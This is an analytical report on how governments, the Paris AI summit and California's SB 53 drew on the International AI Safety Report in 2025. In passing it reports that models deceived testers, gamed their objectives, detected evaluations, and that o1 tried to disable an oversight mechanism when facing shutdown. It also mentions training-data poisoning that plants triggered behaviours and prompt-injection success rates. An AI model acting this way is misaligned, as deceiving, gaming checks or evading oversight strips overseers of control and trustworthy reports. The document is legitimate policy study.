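# How governments and legislatures used the International AI Safety Report in 2025

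## What the Report says and what counts as using it

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. About 30 countries backed it, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. Two shorter supplements, the Key Updates, came out on 15 October and 25 November that year. A second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026.

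The experts wrote the Report to inform policy. In 2025, American states debated bills on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the European Union finished a code of practice for their developers, and the British and American governments published national AI plans. It is hard to establish whether the people behind those documents used the Report, because it contains no recommendation that a government could adopt or reject. Any influence has to be traced through citations, borrowed phrases or lines of argument.

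### Origin and authorship

The countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The UK Government (2024) published an interim edition on 17 May 2024, which went to the second summit in Seoul. On the day the full Report appeared, the UK Government announced that more than 30 countries, including China, France and the United States, had mandated it (*First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*). The announcement named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, as a model for the Report.

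Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they had no such power over the AI Report. Thirty governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The nominees included officials, such as Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office, and academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the independent experts who wrote the Report had, by their own account, "full discretion over its content". The Key Updates say the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no particular policy or regulatory approach.

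Sören Mindermann served as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer under Bengio, and the writing group came mostly from universities and research institutes. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu reviewed the text, as did civil society bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND. Staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) ran the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The UK Government promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participants agreed on a long-term international home. Bengio writes in his foreword that the government had also agreed that the scientists should have complete independence.

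The British state hosted the project and owns the copyright, but the Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. A country that nominated a panel member did not thereby accept the findings or promise to act on them.

The Report gives the number of contributing experts as 96, but the press release and the UK Government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, give it as 100. A policy document that refers to "100 experts" has probably taken its description from the announcement or press coverage, and may not have used the Report itself.

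The experts wrote that they intended the Report to be highly relevant for AI policy but "not in any way prescriptive", and that policymakers have to choose how to balance opportunities and risks. They left the benefits of AI out of scope, although they called them vast and noted that sound policymaking has to weigh both benefits and risks. A government whose 2025 national plan aimed mainly at growth would therefore have found little evidence in the Report on productivity or public services. The Report does describe techniques that companies can use and regulators can require, from pre-release testing to monitoring after release, along with the weaknesses of each. A legislator could use that part as a list of options, but would still have to decide which, if any, to adopt.

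### The passages that policymakers used

Most of the Report's nearly 300 pages are technical, but a few passages in the key findings and the executive summary are aimed directly at decision-makers. The most prominent of these is about what the experts called the "evidence dilemma".

According to the Report, AI capabilities sometimes improve in sudden steps, and risks can grow just as suddenly. Its example is academic cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The Report warns that "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared" and might even make mitigation impossible. But early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", and may burden companies and users for nothing.

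The experts did not say which error is worse. They observed that companies and governments were developing arrangements that may make the choice less stark. Some trigger particular safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, and others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. An opponent of regulation can accurately quote the first half of the passage and a supporter the second, so a reader who wants to know how a policy document used the dilemma can check whether it includes both halves.

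The second element is a classification. The experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- *Malicious use* covers harm that people inflict with the help of AI, through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons.
- *Malfunctions* cover harm that nobody intended: unreliable answers, bias, and loss of control, a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
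- *Systemic risks* arise from the wide deployment of the technology, not from what a single model can do. The list comprises effects on the labour market, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, dependence on a few companies, environmental costs, privacy and copyright.

European Union law and the Report use "systemic risk" differently. In EU law, the term means risks specific to the most capable models, including biological weapons, which the Report classifies as a malicious-use risk. The shared term is therefore not evidence that one document drew on the other.

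The experts also distinguished risks by the state of the evidence, describing several harms as already well established and evidence for additional risks as "gradually emerging". This distinction does not follow the three categories, as the examples in the key findings show.

| Category in the Report | Harms already well established | Risks with growing but disputed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams; non-consensual intimate imagery; child sexual abuse material | AI-enabled hacking; biological attacks |
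| Malfunctions | Biased outputs; unreliable answers | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks (wide deployment) | Privacy violations | Large-scale labour market effects |

"Well established" means that the harm is known to occur, even if no one has measured it well. Reports of harm from fake content were common, for example, but there were no reliable statistics on its frequency, and researchers had found no sign of widespread privacy violations. Experts disagree more deeply about the risks in the right-hand column, specifically about their timing. According to the Report, some experts "think that such risks are decades away", while others think general-purpose AI "could lead to societal-scale harm within the next few years". Contributors broadly agreed that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought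 the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the damage could be so severe.

Anyone who quotes the Report as a warning of imminent catastrophe, or as proof that such fears are speculative, leaves out half of a sentence. Quoting only one end of the forecast for technical progress is also selective, because the experts say progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid".

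The Report also makes two observations about institutions that bear on legislation. Companies know far more about their own systems than governments or outside researchers do, and they often share little before release, for commercial and sometimes safety reasons. Competition may also lead both companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority than they otherwise would. Neither observation is a recommendation, but a lawmaker who favours transparency rules could easily cite the first in support of them.

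The experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Bengio added a chair's note about o3, an OpenAI model whose early test results came out after that date. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", but pointed out that there was not yet any public information on what the model could do outside tests. The note gives only his own view, so a document that cites it is citing the chair rather than the whole group.

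### The two Key Updates

The o3 results had shown the weakness of the annual format before the Report was out. Nine months later, on the day the first Key Update appeared, Bengio and the two lead writers of the supplements, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too fast for one publication a year. According to the Update's foreword, significant changes can happen within months, sometimes weeks.

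The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), dated 15 October 2025, covers capabilities and risks. It attributes much of the year's progress to new training methods that reward a model for correct answers and teach it to work through problems step by step. Earlier gains had come mainly from building larger models. One measure it cites is the "50% time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, this rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year.

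The Update qualifies this with results from more realistic settings. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service work. In large workplace experiments, programmers with AI assistance finished 26% more tasks, but in a small controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with it. Aggregate employment and wages had hardly changed.

On biological risk, one study found that language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at solving problems in virology laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues added that many studies in this area lacked peer review or independent replication, and that researchers still disputed whether AI would give realistic attackers substantial help. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with extra safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did so because they could not rule out that their models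 would give dangerous help, and Google DeepMind did so because it saw an early warning sign. Here companies, rather than governments, faced the evidence dilemma, and they chose to act early.

The second Key Update, of 25 November 2025, covers safeguards and risk management. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they cross a danger threshold. The number had more than doubled within the year. Many measures in these frameworks were voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The update also reports that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden behaviour that a particular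 prompt sets off. Attackers who used prompt injection, feeding a model specially designed inputs to get round its safeguards, still succeeded about half the time if they had ten attempts, although the success rate was falling.

Given these dates, a law passed in September 2025 cannot have drawn on either Update, and a speech given in early November could have drawn on the first but not the second. Policy texts could also have influenced the Updates. The second Update describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process as recent examples of governance, and says it is too early to tell whether such measures work. If the Update and one of these texts agree on some point, the policy text may well be the source.

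### The reception at the Paris summit

Governments had their first chance to use the Report at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after publication. The experts had timed the Report for this summit, which followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote in a joint foreword that the Report laid the foundation for important discussions at the summit. Chappaz also praised the work in the British press release and wanted it to continue in the long term.

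The summit's declaration, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", does not mention the Report, the scientific assessment that the Bletchley summit set in motion. The full text, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety and notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, remarked soon afterwards in a set of lecture slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, that the statement "doesn't even mention" the Report.

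The declaration acknowledges many other texts and initiatives, including the UN's Global Digital Compact, the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy and the Hiroshima process, so lack of space does not explain the gap. It also lists science among its guiding principles and reaffirms a commitment to a different scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN had agreed to set up. The declaration gives no reason for the gap, but some governments may have regarded the UN panel as the proper place for such work from then on.

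A country's position on the declaration also did not show whether it supported the Report. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the British government objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, while the Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the 30 countries that had nominated members of the Report's advisory panel, 24 are on the Canadian list, so most of the Report's backers signed a declaration that leaves it out.

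Several observers thought the summit had treated the Report badly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that the Report was discussed in "a back room" and that companies had to present their safety frameworks off-site, in hotels. Another RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describes banners in the main hall reading "Science, not Science Fiction" and concludes that the hosts sidelined the scientists. It wrongly dates the scientists' mandate to the Seoul summit. The AI forecaster Peter Wildeford was the most critical, writing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit moved the Report to one of many side events and "ignored it completely".

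These writers wanted the summit to be about safety, and their disappointment affects how they describe it. "Ignored completely" is hard to reconcile with a session in a back room. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* even presents the declaration as building on Bletchley and Seoul. But a source with less of a grievance supports the critics. *AI Action Summit report*, published on the website of AI for Good, a platform of the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". It also relays a former Chinese ambassador's comment that the Report was too long to read. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* likewise contrasts the Report's publication with the declaration's lack of substantial safety commitments.

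The French hosts wanted investment and adoption, and the US delegation was openly hostile to a safety agenda. According to a newspaper report cited in a RUSI publication, the US had insisted that the text not mention existential risk. The omission is good evidence of the priorities of the governments that negotiated the declaration, but not of their opinion of the science, which nobody in Paris seems to have disputed on the record.

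### Kinds of use

A search for the Report's title is enough to tell whether the Paris declaration uses the Report. Other documents can use it in less obvious ways.

A *named citation* is a mention of the Report by its title in a policy document, speech or hearing. For example, a ministry might cite the Report in a paper on AI in hospitals to support a sentence about unreliable medical answers. Named citations are the easiest kind of use to find and the easiest to overrate, because adding a title to a footnote may take very little effort.

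An *indirect citation* uses the Report's content through another document that cites it. For example, a university commission might summarise the Report in a study of chatbots in schools, and a parliamentary committee might then quote only the study. The committee would have used the Report's findings, perhaps without opening it. Proving this requires tracing each citation back to the Report and checking that the borrowed content comes from the Report and not from another of the study's sources.

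*Structural borrowing* takes over the Report's categories or line of argument, with or without naming it. A hypothetical bill might require developers to describe their risks under the headings "malicious use", "malfunctions" and "systemic risks" without citing a source, and the match would be too close for coincidence. Most real cases are weaker, because much of what the Report contains is older than the Report. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem similar to the evidence dilemma. He argued that a technology is easy to steer while its effects are still unknown, and hard to steer by the time they have become clear. A senator who argues that government must not wait for certainty about AI may have taken the idea from Collingridge or a newspaper, or may have had no particular source. Bengio also spoke and wrote on AI policy throughout the year and helped to draft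 the EU's Code of Practice, so an idea could have come from him directly rather than from the Report. A convincing claim of structural borrowing needs distinctive wording, a date that fits and, if possible, a known route from one text to the other.

So far, this section has covered how the Report appears in documents. Research on evidence in government has terms for what a report does for the people who use it. From the 1970s onwards, the American sociologist Carol Weiss studied how officials use social science. She found that they seldom acted directly on a finding. More often, ideas from research gradually shaped how they understood a problem, which she called enlightenment. Later scholars commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

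Evidence has an *instrumental* use if it changes a decision. For example, a government might plan to exempt openly downloadable models from a safety-testing rule, then drop the exemption after its officials read in the Report that nobody can recall such a model once it is public. The use is *conceptual* if the evidence changes how people see a problem without changing a decision. A committee that has always discussed AI as a matter of jobs and copyright might read the Report and start asking company witnesses what they know about their models that the government does not. The use is *symbolic* if people use the evidence to support a position they already hold. A minister who founded an AI testing centre in January might quote the Report in June to defend its budget.

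Symbolic use has a poor reputation that is partly unfair. The minister's quotation may be accurate and relevant, and it may save the budget, but it cannot show that the Report gave anyone the idea.

The way a document cites the Report does not establish what function the Report served. A named citation can be purely symbolic, and the officials who struck out the exemption might leave no trace of the Report in the final text. Instrumental use is the hardest to demonstrate because it requires evidence of a change, either from an earlier draft that differs in the relevant place or from a participant who testifies to what changed the decision. Public records seldom contain either. They show far more often that an author knew the Report and found it convenient, which is compatible with all three functions.

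A missing citation means nothing if the document appeared before the Report was published on 29 January 2025 or falls outside the Report's scope. It means more if the document discusses the risks the Report covers and cites other reviews of the same science, and more still if an earlier draft named the Report and the final version does not.

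## California's frontier AI policy report and Senate Bill 53

California is home to many of the leading AI companies, and in September 2025 it became the first American state to enact a law on the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators took much of that law, Senate Bill 53, from a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned. That report drew openly on the International AI Safety Report, whose content therefore reached the statute indirectly. Few of the people who passed it on mentioned where it came from.

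### The veto of SB 1047 and the working group

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing power. It would have required their developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee the rules.

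Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, quotes his veto message at length. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but insisted that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". These two concerns are the two sides of the evidence dilemma described in the Report, which came out four months later.

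He then asked three people to lead a working group: Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their task included an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models", as quoted in a later press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. On 17 June Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report sets out eight principles for state officials but takes no position on any bill. Its motto is "trust but verify", meaning that companies should explain how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check.

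Bengio, one of the experts who reviewed the draft, was among several people who worked on both texts. Rishi Bommasani, who led the writing with Scott Singer, is also listed as an author of the Report, as are Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, who all wrote for or advised the working group. Two other reviewers, Arvind Narayanan and Jessica Newman, had also worked on the Report. These people could have brought ideas directly from the Report, but the overlap makes the citation weaker evidence of influence, because several of them already knew the science and might have written much the same introduction without the Report.

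### What the working group took from the Report

In section 1.3 ("Foundations") of the California report, Bommasani and colleagues say they will "build directly upon" the Report, which they call a "high-quality international effort to forge expert consensus". They use the title of the May 2024 interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but their reference list cites the January 2025 edition. They also count 96 experts, as the Report itself does, rather than the 100 given in the press release. The current title appears in the main text only in section 1.1, so a search for it would miss most of the borrowing.

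They took five things:

- *A definition of artificial general intelligence*: a possible future system that matches or outdoes people at practically every kind of mental work. They add that experts disagree about how to measure it and whether anyone can build it.
- *The evidence dilemma*, which they quote with both halves.
- *A summary of capabilities and limits.* Models could help with small and medium-sized programming tasks, converse in many languages and solve textbook science problems up to graduate level. They could not do household work as robots, carry out research projects of several days on their own, or reliably avoid false statements.
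- *The three risk categories*, including systemic risks in the Report's sense of the term.
- *The two levels of evidence*: established harms, and risks for which the evidence is "unclear but growing".

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cites the International AI Safety Report for the point that exams written for humans may be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. It also cites the finding that recent gains had come largely from scale, with training computation growing about fourfold a year and training data about 2.5-fold.

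The summary is mostly faithful, but Bommasani and colleagues write that some experts believe societal-scale harm could arise "within the next few months", where the Report has "within the next few years". Nothing in the surrounding text explains the change, so it is probably a mistake, but a legislator who read only the California report would have got a much more alarming picture of expert opinion.

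The working group's summary of the Report includes labour market disruption and environmental costs among the systemic risks. However, the executive summary puts both outside the scope of the California report, on the ground that Newsom had asked about the governance of frontier models.

### From thin evidence to disclosure rules

The Report does not say what governments should do about the evidence dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues used the dilemma to argue that, since acting early and waiting both carry a risk, the state should begin with measures that produce evidence, then use that evidence to decide whether it needs stronger ones. They call this "evidence-generating policy", and most of the California report is about three forms of it.

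*Transparency* means that developers publish how they acquire data, manage safety and security, test models before release, and track their use afterwards. *Third-party access* means that outside researchers can test models for risks without fear that the company will ban or sue them. The working group favoured a legal safe harbour like the one security researchers have. *Adverse event reporting* means that developers must report certain harms to the government, and users may, much as airlines and vaccine makers already report incidents. Whistleblower protection supports all three, because employees can reveal what a company has chosen not to publish.

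The evidence dilemma supports this conclusion only if the measures impose little burden. Otherwise they are open to the same objection as any other premature rule. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry is too immature to have reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which more of one good thing necessarily means less of another. They think companies could disclose much more with little harm to security or trade secrets, since they already produce most of the information for their own use. This is plausible for published safety policies but less clear for incident reporting, where they cite an estimate that one federal agency's review of mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be larger, but they also note that people comply poorly even with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.

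The argument also depends on the evidence arriving in time, and the working group's proposals do less to ensure that. The Report warned that capabilities might leap while policymakers wait. An incident database mostly records harm that has already occurred, and a disclosure rule does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Report describes several ways to ease the dilemma, and requiring developers to show evidence of safety before release would address a sudden leap more directly. The working group asked for disclosure of companies' safety cases but did not make release depend on them.

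The California report's case for these measures probably depends very little on the International AI Safety Report. Sections 2 to 5 argue for them from history and industry data, which do not require an international scientific panel. Tobacco companies had their own research on the harm from smoking while they publicly cast doubt on the link. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single mild sentence that the companies had lobbied for, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over the next 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that firms know more about their products than regulators do and may not volunteer what they know. For AI, they cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which major developers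 averaged 31% for openness about risk mitigation and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

The idea of evidence-generating policy has other sources. When Bommasani and colleagues introduce the term, they cite a 2025 paper on evidence-based AI policy and a critique of that concept by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Bommasani wrote the 2025 paper with all three leaders of the working group and others. The measures were older than these papers. SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections and the publication of redacted safety records, and companies had promised public transparency at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

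The working group also answered the dilemma without drawing on the Report, by broadening what counts as evidence. Its members argued that policymakers can rely on simulations, tests and historical comparisons as well as on harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. If so, policymakers had more evidence than the dilemma suggests.

The Report lent authority to the working group's account of the science. Newsom had rejected a bill for lack of science, and the working group could now describe the state of that science in about three pages, citing experts from 30 countries, without conducting its own review. The Report may also have shaped how the writers framed the problem, but because the two documents share authors, readers cannot tell from the text whether the writers learned anything from it.

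### Marginal risk and the evidence of 2025

The Report lists many risks but gives no instruction about which a government should tackle first. To set priorities, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers "center their calculus around the *marginal risk*", meaning the risk that a model adds to those already present from earlier technology, such as search engines. The marginal risk is small if a chatbot repeats facts about a virus that anyone can find online, but large if it can guide a beginner through laboratory steps that used to require years of training. For this idea they cite earlier work on openly released models, including a 2024 article in *Science* by Bommasani and others, rather than the Report.

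The test stops legislators from blaming AI for harms that would occur anyway, but the result depends on the baseline. A capable model may add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine but hardly any compared with last year's models, even though the total risk keeps growing with each release. It is even harder to apply the test to loss of control, because no earlier technology offers an obvious comparison. Some people who commented on the draft found the term unclear.

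The working group also went beyond the Report's evidence. The Report's cut-off was in December 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in section 1.4 that evidence of risk had grown even since their own draft of March 2025. Most of their new sources were system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's abilities and safety tests:

- In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk level as medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity and for the autonomy of its models. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
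- Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" in February that its next model would need stronger safeguards. In May it applied them to Claude Opus 4.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks, and that a version from the next few months might reach its critical threshold.

California's frontier AI policy report also cited the virology result that Bengio and his colleagues used four months later in the first Key Update, and named OpenAI's o3 as the model that had achieved it. It described models that had deceived their testers, exploited loopholes in their objectives, or detected that they were being evaluated. The report called these effects "currently benign" and said the tests often differed considerably from the real world.

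This part of the California report departs from the International AI Safety Report, which described the evidence on weapons and loss of control as still contested, and it relies mainly on what the companies say. The system cards came from firms whose openness the working group itself rated as poor, and which could have chosen to publish less. That supports compulsory disclosure, but it is also a reason to treat the new evidence with some caution, because a company might understate a danger to protect its product or overstate one to advertise its abilities.

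Section 6, which summarises the comments on the draft without naming anyone, includes several about evidence. Some respondents were unsure what evidence-based policy could mean while companies hold most of the information. Others listed developments that the draft had missed, including newer evidence of risk and the question of whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. In response, the working group added several paragraphs of new evidence to the introduction. Other respondents criticised the historical cases, arguing that AI companies publish safety reports and cooperate far more than tobacco or oil companies did. The working group kept the cases but denied any suggestion that AI companies share those companies' motives, and acknowledged that it still disagreed with many of the critics. Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone objected to the Report as a source.

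### How SB 53 took up the California report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, three weeks before the Report was published. The bill was modest at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes just two parts: a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and protection for whistleblowers who report "critical risks". Both ideas came from SB 1047. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

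In July, a month after the final California report, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a much larger bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added more of the working group's ideas. Its staff wrote in their analysis that developers would have to state the capability thresholds at which they take action, and Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee had also required third-party audits. At a hearing on 11 September, Wiener told members that "we then incorporated aspects of that working report into SB 53", according to CalMatters' transcript.

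This is good evidence of instrumental use of the California report, because the earlier version of the bill lacked these provisions and its author, Wiener, explained where they came from. But Wiener had wanted safety protocols and audits since 2024, so the report may have given him political cover more than new ideas. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light".

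The text of the law nevertheless clearly draws on the working group's report. The enacted version, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that copy several of the group's principles almost word for word, including one about policymakers who "align incentives to simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how complex that question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations are closely based on the criteria of determination time, measurability and external verifiability in section 5 of the California report.

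Wiener and his colleagues did not adopt all of the working group's recommendations. The last amendments, on 5 September, removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protections. The working group had named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency, but the corresponding finding in the law omits third-party evaluations. The law still requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to involve any.

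It is unclear who asked for these changes. *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, reports that Wiener did not remember the details and that a spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The public record therefore shows what was added to the bill in July, but has much less information on what was removed in September.

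Opponents of the bill also relied on the California report. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted its warning against thresholds based on developer size, and argued that a bill aimed at companies with large revenues would miss small firms with dangerous models. The report supported their argument, since the working group had used the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of this problem. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice. By September, both sides treated the California report as an authority and cited the parts that supported their position.

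Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as adopting key elements of the working group's report. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public may also submit reports, so the law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, as the working group recommended.

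### Where the Report is named

One of the findings in SB 53 contains the International AI Safety Report's risk categories. It refers to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The Legislature did not name the Report in the findings. Two other findings refer to the working group or its report, and one of these also mentions testimony from legislative hearings.

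The first two category names match the Report's, and the examples are three of the four risks that the Report describes as having growing but disputed evidence. The omitted risk, large-scale disruption of the labour market, belongs to the Report's third category, systemic risks, which is also omitted. The dates are consistent with the Report being the source, and the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, records the steps in between.

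Bommasani and colleagues explicitly credited the Report when they wrote that some risks have unclear but growing evidence, and they listed four. The bill's co-sponsors, a group of advocacy organisations, quoted this sentence in their letter of support, but replaced the labour market with an ellipsis and attributed the sentence to the California report. Wiener's own statement lists the same three remaining risks and also credits only the working group. It refers to "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", omitting the word "unclear". The statute also lists only three of the four risks, does not give the list's source, and expresses less uncertainty than the original sentence.

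The Report's classification reached the people who used it in the final stages through an indirect citation, and they may not have known its source. They also used it for a purpose the experts had not intended. The experts had grouped these risks together because the evidence about them was disputed, while the sponsors treated the group as the dangers the bill should address. That is not necessarily a misuse, since a law designed to gather evidence ought to concentrate on risks where evidence is lacking, and the co-sponsors said the bill would "gather more evidence" about these.

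The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did cite the Report by name in its analysis for the hearing of 11 September. Committee staff introduced it as the work of "nearly 100 internationally recognized experts" under Bengio, and used it for the definition of artificial general intelligence, the three risk categories and, again, both halves of the evidence dilemma. Some of their wording comes from the California report. Both texts, for instance, describe loss of control as models that operate in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer". But the staff evidently consulted the Report itself too, because they gave page numbers, which the California report does not, and cited it for points the working group had left out, such as a projection that some models would use about 10,000 times as much training computation in 2030 as in 2023.

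The analysis departed from the Report in one respect. It listed "workforce displacement" among the risks that had already had real-world impacts, whereas the Report put large-scale labour market effects among the disputed risks.

All of these citations are in the background sections. To justify the bill's provisions, the staff quoted the working group on marginal risk, thresholds, transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The hearing took place six days after the last amendments, so the analysis cannot have influenced the text. The same committee had amended the bill in July, and its staff may have known the Report by then, but they presented those amendments as recommendations of the working group.

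The law requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use only inside the company. The committee justified this rule with a passage of the California report based on experiments with particular models. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when it was led to believe that it faced a shutdown. Elsewhere in the California report, the working group summarized the Report as noting that internal use might affect the pace of AI development in ways that are hard to predict, but the committee's justification did not depend on that remark.

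### Catastrophic risk and the Report's list

SB 53 covers far fewer dangers than the Report. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour specified in the Act.

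| Risk in the Report | Place in SB 53's definition |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Included if the model gives expert-level assistance; radiological and nuclear weapons are added |
| Cyberattacks | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Scams | Included only as theft or extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Abusive imagery; manipulation of public opinion | Not included |
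| Loss of control | Included as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
| Bias; unreliable answers | Not included |
| Systemic risks (labour market, concentration, environment, privacy, copyright) | Not included |

The definition leaves out most of the harms for which the Report found the strongest evidence and consists largely of those for which it found the evidence disputed. This is because the definition requires a single, very large incident. Bias and privacy violations can affect millions of people, but they seldom kill 50 at once. The requirement also excludes systemic risks in the Report's sense, because a slow loss of jobs across an economy is not an incident.

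The International AI Safety Report classes cyberattacks as malicious use, in which a human attacker gets help from AI. SB 53 mentions AI-enabled hacking in its findings, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a criminal group directs a model at every step seems to fall outside that definition, however much damage it does.

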